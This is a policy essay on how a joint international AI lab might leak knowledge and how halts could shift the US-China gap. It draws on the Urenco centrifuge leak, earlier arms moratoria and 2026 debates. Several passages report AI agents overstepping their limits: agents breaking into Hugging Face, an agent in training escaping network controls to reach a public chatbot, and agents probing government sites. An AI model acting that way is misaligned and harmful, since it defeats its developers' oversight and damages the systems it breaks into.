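Researchers know things that a model's weights and outputs don't contain, such as which experiments failed, which problems appear only in very large runs, and why the lab chose one design over another. Their government would still need chips and time to train a model using this knowledge, but the knowledge could greatly reduce the compute needed. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, a programme that gained methods six months ahead of its own could match its current models with about 40% of the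 compute.

Some researchers take documents too. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors had accused him of copying more than 500 files. A member of a joint lab would have less need to steal documents, since it could openly send people to work there and later ask for them back.

Seconded staff would eventually take their knowledge home even without a halt, but a halt would send many of them home at once, when the lab had little for them to do. Their knowledge would then stay current until training resumed. The lab could keep more of them by moving them to safety research, which a halt should make more urgent, but it could not easily keep people whose governments recalled them.

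The leading member may gain the most knowledge during a halt. The companies that MacAskill suggests as contractors for Intelsat for AGI are all American-owned. If a contractor's engineers returned to their company during a halt, they would take the lab's newest methods with them, unless the contract forbade it. MAGIC would probably employ people from many countries, so more of its knowledge would reach trailing members.

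### Khan and Urenco's centrifuges

The closest precedent for a leak from a joint enterprise involves a non-member country. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at higher concentrations, bombs. The three countries' company, Urenco, was to produce only reactor fuel.

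Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm called FDO in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan's clearance did not cover the most secret work, but he soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help Pakistan build one.

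That autumn Khan's employer, FDO, sent him to Almelo for 16 days to help translate German documents about a newer centrifuge. The work gave him access to secret designs, and by later accounts his colleagues let him move around with little supervision. One colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and reported him. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. In December he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not return to his job.

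Khan took with him knowledge of two centrifuge designs, one Dutch and one German, and of their parts suppliers. The supplier list may have mattered as much as the designs, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the components and bought them in Europe. Khan was running his own enrichment laboratory by mid-1976. The laboratory first enriched uranium in 1978 and produced material suitable for weapons in the early 1980s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

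Legal action came too late to matter. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. Meanwhile, Khan's network began selling centrifuge technology abroad, and its customers eventually included Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Joint ownership gave more people access to the secrets, though it did not cause this leak. An employee of a Dutch subcontractor gained access to a German design because the partners were pooling their work and needed it translated. A joint AI lab would have more partners, and probably contractors in several countries. Each member could vet its own citizens carefully and still lose secrets through another member's supplier.

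The time Pakistan needed offers limited reassurance, because a state could use knowledge or weights from a joint AI lab sooner. Even with the centrifuge designs in hand, Khan's laboratory took more than two years to enrich any uranium and several more to make weapons material. A programme that already had the chips would need months rather than years to make use of knowledge about training methods. Copied weights would be useful almost at once. Khan had no equivalent, since he could not carry home a working plant.

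Urenco later found a way to share the benefits of its centrifuges without sharing the technology. It moved centrifuge design and manufacture into a separate company, Enrichment Technology Company, which it has owned jointly with the French nuclear industry since 2006. That company has supplied centrifuges to plants in France and the US as "black boxes", meaning that the operators run the plants and sell the enriched uranium but do not get the knowledge needed to build the machines.

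A joint lab could offer its models on terms similar to those for enriched uranium, letting members use the models online while keeping the weights and methods to itself. The comparison is imperfect because members could train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation, whereas buyers of enriched uranium learn little from it about how to build a centrifuge.

### Shared research and code

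Members that pay for a lab will want more than access to its products, and may ask for its research papers, training code, data and practice tasks. Papers transfer ideas, and code also transfers the many small decisions that make the ideas work. Practice tasks could be especially useful if Beren is right that the largest improvements come from reinforcement learning. A member would still need chips to use any of these, so they would help China more than New Zealand.

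An outsider gets only what it can steal or what the lab publishes, but a member may have a legal right to the rest, and the lab would find it hard to refuse its owners something they had paid for. Knowledge would flow both ways as long as national programmes also published. MTS Live notes that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

Much of this sharing would happen without a halt, but a halt adds a reason for more, because members must decide whether the danger is real and when it has passed. Test results would show them what the halted model can do. To judge how reliable those results are, members might also want to know how the lab trained the model and how the testers drew out its abilities. Without this information, they would have to trust the lab's judgement on whether to stop or continue, but a trailing programme that received it would learn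 which methods had worked.

Safety findings cause less difficulty. A method for detecting deception, for example, helps every member keep its own models under control. But some safety findings also make models more useful, such as a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably.

### Inspections

Inspectors could learn how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how much power they use and perhaps which programs they run, which is mostly knowledge about hardware and scale. A trained engineer might infer something from this about a model's size or how the lab divides work between chips, but would still be far from able to build the model. Records of training runs would reveal much more than a visit to the site.

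Membership matters more for inspection than for any other channel, because a state outside the agreement has no right to inspect. A halt would cause much of the leakage through inspection, since members would want to confirm that the lab and their rivals had stopped. The leading member's inspectors would also learn about the trailing state's programme, which could correct the exaggerated fears that make exit from the agreement more likely.

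Centrifuge owners faced the same problem. In talks that ended in 1983, six countries with an interest in the technology, including the three Urenco countries, agreed with international inspectors on how to check enrichment plants. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for signs that an operator is making weapons material, but the arrangements limit what they can learn about the machines. AI is harder to inspect in this way because a forbidden training run may look like permitted work unless inspectors can examine the computation, whereas a change to the pipework between centrifuges is visible.

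### What splitting the weights would stop

Intelsat for AGI's split weights, which take six of the nine founders to decrypt, are a defence against only some of these leaks.

| Channel | While the model is locked in storage | While the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Thieves need the parts held by six founders | Weights are readable on the chips that run the model |
| Distillation | Nobody can collect new answers | No protection |
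| Returning staff | No protection | No protection |
| Shared research and code | No protection | No protection |
| Inspections | Inspectors can confirm that a file is unchanged without reading it | Little protection |

The lab could encrypt its code in the same way, but its researchers need to read and change it every day. Encryption also cannot protect what they remember. If Urenco had locked up its drawings, it would still have had to give the translators access to them.

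The benefit of splitting the weights therefore depends on what the members halt. If they stop frontier training but keep using the lab's best model, readable copies remain in every data centre that serves it, and distillation continues. If they also withdraw the model and erase the working copies, both leaks stop, though members keep any copies and answers they have already saved. But members then lose the service they joined the lab to get, and a national programme with a slightly weaker model becomes more valuable to its owner.

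Specialised chips can reduce the remaining risk of theft by keeping weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. This would make the weights harder for a contractor or a criminal to steal. A government would have much more opportunity to defeat the protection if it controlled the data centre for months, as it could during a halt.

Another weakness of the threshold is that any six of the eight founders other than the US could read the weights without American consent if they had the encrypted file, even though they could not win a vote to release them. Requiring all nine parts would prevent this, but would let any founder lock the model permanently. Requiring the American part and any five others would match the plan's rule for major decisions, but would also make the US the only founder that could never lose control of the weights to the others.

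## What happened in earlier halts

States have several times agreed to stop work on a weapon while some of them were behind. Three of these agreements lasted for years, and a trailing state was the first to break or leave each one. AI companies' halts so far have been much shorter, and each restrained only the company that chose it.

| Halt | Length | Who was behind | First to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
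| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | 2 years 10 months | Soviet Union and Britain | Soviet Union, with two days' notice |
| Battleship building, 1922–1936 | Almost 15 years | Japan, France and Italy | Japan, with two years' notice |
| Biological weapons, since 1972 | Still in force | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, in secret |
| OpenAI's training, 2026 | Two weeks, then 11 days | Competitors that did not halt | Nobody |

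### The nuclear test moratorium

In the 1950s the US, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the Soviet Union had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s, and that at the end of March 1958 it announced it was stopping its tests unilaterally. Senior American officials opposed a ban because they thought the US needed tests to stay ahead.

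The timing suited the Soviet Union. Its designers had successfully tested a much more efficient hydrogen bomb that February (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*), while the US was about to start a large test series called Hardtack. An American working group called a stop before the end of Hardtack undesirable, according to a 1958 record published by the State Department. The group expected the US to have tested warhead designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of the year.

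In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then hurried through some last tests, and the Soviet Union carried on until 3 November. Members of a joint lab might rush their training runs in the same way if they knew a halt was coming.

Both superpowers kept adding to their nuclear stockpiles during the moratorium, although Wellerstein judges that the lack of tests stifled innovation in warheads. Laboratories could still do calculations and very small experiments. Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments that each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, mainly to check that weapons would not go off by accident.

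Two other countries also narrowed the gap. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. French scientists had been working towards this for years, so the halt did not speed them up, but they advanced while the countries ahead of them had stopped testing. Britain joined the moratorium and gained through spillover from the US, which gave it weapon designs under an agreement of July 1958. British engineers spent part of the moratorium adapting an American hydrogen bomb for their own aircraft.

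The moratorium seems to have preserved the US lead over the Soviet Union. In July 1961 a panel of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President Kennedy on whether to resume testing. The panel concluded, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, that the US would keep some of its lead "for some time" if neither side tested, but that the two would probably reach the same general level fairly soon if both resumed. It also concluded that the Soviet Union could take the lead in as little as three to four years if it alone tested, secretly and underground.

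The moratorium lasted 34 months, so even if the Soviet Union had cheated from the first day, it could hardly have overtaken the US in this way. The panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had cheated. American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity, but other kinds of work could explain it equally well. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 shows none between November 1958 and September 1961.

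Inspections might have settled the question at the time, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted them. According to Burr and Montford, he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A trailing state might likewise refuse inspections during an AI halt to hide how far behind it is, and the leading state could easily mistake the refusal for a sign of cheating.

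### How the Soviet Union left, and what it gained

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later and set off 45 explosions in 65 days. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons by the Soviet count and as many as 63 by American estimates.

Accounts differ on how long the Soviet government had been preparing to resume testing. John Foster, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, saw every sign of careful and deliberate preparation. He wrote this in the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who had helped run the American tests. American intelligence analysts were less sure that the Soviet Union had planned all along to resume testing. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* says that contingency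 work at the test sites had been under way for many months but that Soviet leaders probably decided to test only in late July.

Wellerstein puts the decision slightly earlier, since Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. They built the 50-megaton bomb in about four months, using a casing left over from a project abandoned years before. These accounts are compatible if the Soviet Union kept its sites and staff ready at little cost and decided late to resume testing. A member of an AI halt could likewise keep idle chips ready and prepare a training run without having decided to leave.

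The US had let its own readiness decline. It had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and many of the staff had moved to other work. It still managed a small underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet one, because its laboratories had kept some experienced people working on related projects. The editors who finished Ogle's book after his death attribute this to luck, not planning.

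The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. The editors were veterans of the test programme who argued against a test ban, so they had reason to stress the moratorium's damage. Politics also caused some of the delay. Kennedy's advisers persuaded him not to test larger weapons immediately, and the White House contrasted its own fallout-free tests with the Soviet ones.

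American views of what the Soviet Union had gained varied too. Time described the National Security Council's discussion of the results as perhaps the grimmest meeting of Kennedy's presidency. The scientists who analysed the debris were impressed, but their findings were mixed. Bethe, Foster and colleagues, in *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16* (1962), counted 12 tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons. Three seemed to confirm designs from 1958, and a fourth closely resembled a design from that year. At least two showed modest but significant improvements, and three left debris unlike that of the others. The panel thought the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology in one class of light warheads.

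The disagreement continued after another Soviet test series in 1962. *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense* reported considerable progress in weapons of 400 to 1,200 kilotons. The State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee, February 27* concluded that advances in weapons below a megaton had no major military significance. Both could be right, because better warheads make little military difference when each side can already destroy the other's cities.

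Most of the Soviet gain probably came from leaving the moratorium first. Designers could collect ideas while testing was paused, but they needed explosions to find out which ones worked. The halt itself helped the Soviet Union mainly by making the US slower to respond.

Khrushchev had other reasons to leave besides catching up, and catching up may not have been the main one. Soviet military leaders were pressing for tests, but Wellerstein considers the Berlin crisis the real trigger. Andrei Sakharov, who led the work on the 50-megaton bomb, told Khrushchev in July that new tests would achieve little technically, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. An AI halt could similarly collapse over a dispute about Taiwan or trade that had nothing to do with the joint lab.

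The huge bomb also distorted the American response. Livermore's scientists had told the US Air Force in the late 1950s that they could build a 60-megaton weapon without testing it, so the Soviet record did not prove that the Soviets were ahead. The White House publicly dismissed such weapons as militarily unnecessary, but in March 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set a formal requirement for an American bomb of very high yield. After a state leaves an AI halt, the leader might similarly copy its rival's most spectacular result, whether or not it was useful.

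### The naval holiday

The longest halt was in battleship building. In February 1922 the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The limits for the US, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3, and those for France and Italy were lower. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new ships of these types for ten years, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936.

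Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength and got 60%. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it would accept the lower figure, so the US had no reason to offer more. The US, as the leader, knew the trailing state's limit, whereas the trailing member in the voting game described earlier had to guess the leader's.

Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a limit of 60% of US capital ship tonnage in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty because he thought Japan would do even worse in a race. In 1916 the US had planned 16 new battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan was already spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. A trailing state may therefore want a halt to stop the leader from pulling further ahead, even if it has no hope of catching up. Other Japanese admirals never accepted Katō's reasoning and spent the next decade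 trying to end the limit.

Japan meanwhile built the ships that the 1922 treaty still allowed. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit their number or restrict destroyers and submarines. Japan completed 12 heavy cruisers in about ten years and developed large destroyers and long-range submarines. Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards its carrier limit, so in 1929 it began building a small one, the Ryūjō. The London treaty closed that loophole and limited the smaller classes of ship, but allowed Japan about 70% of American strength in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines.

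Quality was harder to limit. In the 1930s Japan introduced a torpedo that could travel about 20 kilometres at high speed, several times as far as American ones. Japan also cheated on a modest scale, building several cruisers that were heavier than it declared and designing one class so that it could later replace the six-inch guns with eight-inch ones. An AI halt that limited only the size of training runs, as Intelsat for AGI does for national programmes, would leave similar room for better algorithms and further training of existing models.

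The gap narrowed partly because the US did not build all the ships it was entitled to. Congress would not pay for them until 1934, when it authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits. A joint lab could face the same problem if the leading member used a halt to save money while the trailing member spent as much as the rules allowed.

Japan left the treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. Its navy was already studying designs for the Yamato, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Japan began building the ship in November 1937, and it entered service in December 1941. By then the US was building far more ships than Japan could. By the end of 1944, the US had completed ten new battleships and Japan had completed two.

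The leader's greater industrial capacity thus restored its advantage, but only after the gap had been unusually small for several years. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. They gave this as one reason for going to war in 1941 rather than later. Japan's decision illustrates the danger that a trailing state will act before its temporary gain fades.

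### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Japan's departure from the naval treaties gave the other powers time to respond. When the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the other members were not certain of it for many years.

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the US then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but it allows defensive research and has no inspectors.

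The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme. Alongside its military laboratories it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the whole programme. Soviet biology was behind because the state had suppressed genetics under Stalin, and leading scientists won money to rebuild the field partly by telling the government what weapons the research might produce. They could also learn from the new genetic engineering methods that Western biologists were publishing, so knowledge still spilled over from the West after the US had stopped its weapons work.

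Other countries had grounds for suspicion. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

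By then the programme had antibiotic-resistant bacteria, weaponised smallpox virus, and factories that could make large quantities of anthrax. The US had nothing comparable because it had stopped. It is less clear how many of the genetically altered strains became usable weapons.

This lead brought the Soviet Union little political benefit. Its government could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and the US relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A secret AI programme could be more useful, since a government could use a model to break into foreign networks or speed up its research without revealing that the model existed.

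Mistaken fears helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had believed the US had a secret programme too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Earlier visits might have removed that justification, although the leaders of a programme with so many employees and its own budget could have found another.

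### The AI halts of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its agents had misbehaved. The first halt came after the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company meant to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

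The second halt began on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The company stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The halt ended on 1 October. ChatGPT kept working throughout, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

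OpenAI said that it would start a new run rather than resume the one in which the agent had escaped. A halt can therefore set a developer back by more than the days it lasts. The earlier calculations assumed that the lab would restart from where it had stopped. If a joint lab abandoned a half-trained model, it would also lose the work already done on it, and a trailing programme would close the gap by that much more.

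OpenAI's competitors did not stop when it did. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the month of the break-in, and in August Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. However, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the summer's incidents and then largely restarted it. 北京商报 adds that Anthropic froze some of its training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

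Kimi K3 provides little evidence about the effect of a pause, because Moonshot must have done most of the training beforehand. Any progress a competitor made during OpenAI's pauses would appear months later, in models that also reflected many other changes.

The effect would be too small to measure anyway. The two pauses lasted 25 days altogether. Even if OpenAI had stopped all research on those days, a follower at its usual distance would have gained less than a month on it. One of the capability scores discussed earlier has a margin of error equivalent to almost four months.

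New safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. If that increase applied to all of its research compute, research would be about 9% slower by the square-root rule used earlier, a loss of just over a month of progress each year. The true figure is lower, because the monitoring covers only part of the work. A joint lab might also lose more time to the safeguards it adopted during a halt than to the halt itself, and a trailing programme without those safeguards would gain on it for as long as they stayed in place.

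While OpenAI paused, other American developers kept training, so followers still had new models to learn from, and OpenAI could learn from those models too when it resumed. A joint lab's halt would cut off that source of progress. A single company is also unlikely to halt long enough to show whether followers could catch up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

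In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Repeated pauses might add up to a measurable delay, but it would be hard to distinguish from slowdowns the company made for other reasons.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was a different kind of interruption because it stopped people from using the company's models but did not stop the company from training them. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched them off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW, so it may have slowed some research. The government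 lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

Such a suspension should widen the gap, because the leader can keep training while followers lose access to its best models. In the earlier example, a trailing programme does half of its own research, so losing all spillover for 19 days would put it nine or ten days further behind. The real effect was probably smaller, because followers could still use older models and those of other American companies.

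### How far the comparison goes

In all three weapons cases a trailing state left first, but in the exit model the leader was likely to leave. The difference probably comes from what each halt stopped. The test moratorium and the battleship holiday restrained every member's national programme, so they roughly preserved the existing ranking, which suited the leaders and frustrated states that wanted to rise. A halt that stopped only a joint lab would let trailing national programmes gain on the leader, giving it more reason to leave.

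The weapons cases are therefore a better guide to MAGIC, which would ban large training runs everywhere else, than to designs that let national programmes continue. Under MAGIC, the leading member should worry more about whether a trailing member is preparing to leave or cheat than about how it votes.

Britain was behind the US in nuclear weapons but kept to the testing moratorium until the Soviet Union ended it. Britain could advance without testing because it received American designs. Members of a joint lab might have a similar reason to stay if they kept access to its models during a halt. But Britain was a close ally that depended on the US for much else, so its compliance is weak evidence of how China would behave.

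None of these halts involved a joint laboratory. Urenco's owners pooled secret work, but they never had to decide whether to stop it because of a sudden danger. In the weapons cases, no state gave up a share of a common product by halting, so those cases offer no evidence on whether that loss would deter bad-faith halts. Three cases are also too few to show how often trailing states leave, especially since these three are famous partly because they broke down.

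Weapons also spread more slowly than software. Panofsky's panel thought the Soviet Union would need at least three years of one-sided testing to take the lead, while the AI Futures Project expects a follower to catch up with a halted AI leader in about one year. A state with copied weights would need even less time. The US had almost five years to start rebuilding its fleet between the end of the naval limits and the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the leading member of a joint AI lab might have only months after a halt broke down.

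## What American and Chinese officials and analysts expect from a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Within days, in September 2026, politicians in Washington warned that this would help China, and commentators in China described it as a way to hold their country back. If a slowdown simply helped whichever country was behind, only the American side should have objected.

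These reactions are some of the best evidence of how a leading and a trailing state might vote on a halt, but they were about whether American companies should slow down, perhaps along with China. Nobody was discussing a joint lab, and most people who wanted a slowdown did not want training to stop.

### The fear of handing China the lead

President Trump said that whoever wins AI, wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create but said that the US had to stay ahead. Qi (2026) relayed Johnson's and Bessent's remarks to readers of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

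Johnson's warning makes sense if the US stops and China doesn't. In the running example, a trailing programme catches up after 8.3 months of such a halt. A US government that expected this would vote against almost any halt that left China's national programme running, and under Intelsat for AGI its 52% stake would let it block one.

Bessent may be easier to persuade than his September remarks suggest. In May he named two key risks, runaway AI and weaponisation, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. A government that takes the danger seriously could oppose slowing down alone but support a halt that also bound China.

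The journalist Elliot Leavy (2026) made a broader case against slowing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He argues that a country can win either by making the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, that everyone else builds on, or by being the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan calls for inspectors inside the labs, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

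Downloads measure popularity, not capability, so they are weak evidence about the gap. But they suggest that a halt might help a trailing member win users and influence abroad, even if its models got no closer to the joint lab's best. The earlier calculations left out this gain. The lab would probably keep its weights secret and would release nothing new during a halt, while the trailing member could keep publishing free models.

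### The fear of permanent second place

Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, thinks it is the leader that wants everyone else to slow down, because it finds it harder to stay ahead. He thinks American companies became nervous as Chinese models improved, and he expects none of them to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

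Ma describes a bad-faith halt by the leading member. A halt that binds every member keeps the gap at its current size, which benefits a leader that expects the gap to shrink. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 just after a successful test series, so trailing states are not the only ones that can time a halt for advantage.

The argument depends on the American lead shrinking. Both Qi and Euronews (2026) cite Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Euronews adds that a country closing the gap this fast doesn't typically agree to slow down. But a percentage on one scale can't be converted directly into months, and later evidence, such as the revised Artificial Analysis index, was less favourable to China. If China is falling further behind, a halt that binds both sides would protect it from losing more ground, much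 as the Washington treaty protected Japan.

Mistrust of this kind predates the September debate. The Townhall columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the US and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to work towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, but it shows why a precedent that reassures Americans might alarm a Chinese negotiator.

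Some American scholars expect China to act on this fear. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the US must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal in which both countries slow down. They are open to cooperation, and argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models.

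If the US threatened to throttle China, China would weigh second place under the deal against being throttled, rather than against open competition, which it might win. The deal would then look better to China even though its terms were the same. The threat would work only if China believed that the US would carry it out and that the damage would be worse than staying behind. It would also leave the original grievance in place, as the battleship limits did in Japan.

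The word "permanently" leaves open a deal that lets China catch up. Such a deal would meet China's objection but raise Johnson's again.

Leaving China no prospect of catching up also carries a risk. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. It cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

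### Why both fears can be right

Johnson and Ma disagree about what would continue during a slowdown. The table applies the running example to six year-long arrangements, with China as the trailing programme. In the arrangements where US controls tighten, they are assumed to halve the spillover rate and slow China's own research by a fifth.

| Arrangement | Chinese programme after a year |
|---|---|
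| US stops, China continues | 1.8 months ahead |
| US works at half speed, China continues | 2.2 months behind |
| US works at half speed, China continues under tighter controls | 4.6 months behind |
| Both work at half speed | 4.1 months behind |
| Both stop | 6.0 months behind |
| Both work at half speed, with tighter controls on China | 6.5 months behind |

Johnson has the top row in mind, and Ma has something like the last two. An American who supports "slowing down" while tightening export controls may picture the third row, in which the US gives up part of its lead. A Chinese official who hears the same words may suspect that the US will later ask China to slow down too, leaving China further behind than it started.

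If both countries slowed to half speed, an American official could truthfully say that the US lead had halved, and a Chinese official could truthfully say that it had not changed, because the lead can be measured in progress or in time. The gap in progress would shrink because the Chinese programme could still learn from what American labs had already done, and it would eventually settle at three months of progress at normal speed. At half speed, the US would need six months to make that much progress, so China would still reach each level of capability six months after the US.

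Which fear applies depends on the design of the joint lab. The American fear that China would use a halt to catch up fits a halt that stops only the lab. The Chinese fear of being kept behind fits a halt under MAGIC, which would also hold back national programmes. Because a Chinese vote for a halt under MAGIC would keep China behind for longer, it would be better evidence of real concern about the danger than a vote to halt only the lab.

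### Slowing by no more than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm could do. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

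Amodei says pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same kind of outside evaluation, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction.

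According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and thinks it could let China dominate democracies militarily. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he also considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

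Under this rule, the size of the US lead limits how much time the US can gain by slowing down. If it is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year, it gives up six months of progress and gains six months for safety work. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but recent estimates of the lead range from three to nine months, which is too short to provide that much time on its own. Fading spillover might extend the time gained to about a year, but to get two years the US would need a larger lead or China's cooperation.

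Export controls are central to the plan. Anthropic thinks that, together with curbs on distillation, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about the extra time Amodei wants. If that estimate is too high, the plan delivers much less time. Even if it is right, the plan depends on pushing China further back while asking it to coordinate, as Chinese critics noticed at once. Qi describes the essay as a plea for safety that is really meant to protect the American lead.

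*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects a halt more firmly, calling it infeasible and undesirable, though Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He would seek coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei thinks the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and agrees with him. Parrack's analysis of compute supports this view.

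Amodei's position suggests that even Americans who fear AI might vote against an open-ended halt of a joint lab. They would probably prefer a slower schedule, or a halt short enough to leave the US ahead.

Other supporters of slowing have set conditions without predicting what would happen to the gap. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Signing does not commit anyone to slow down now. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

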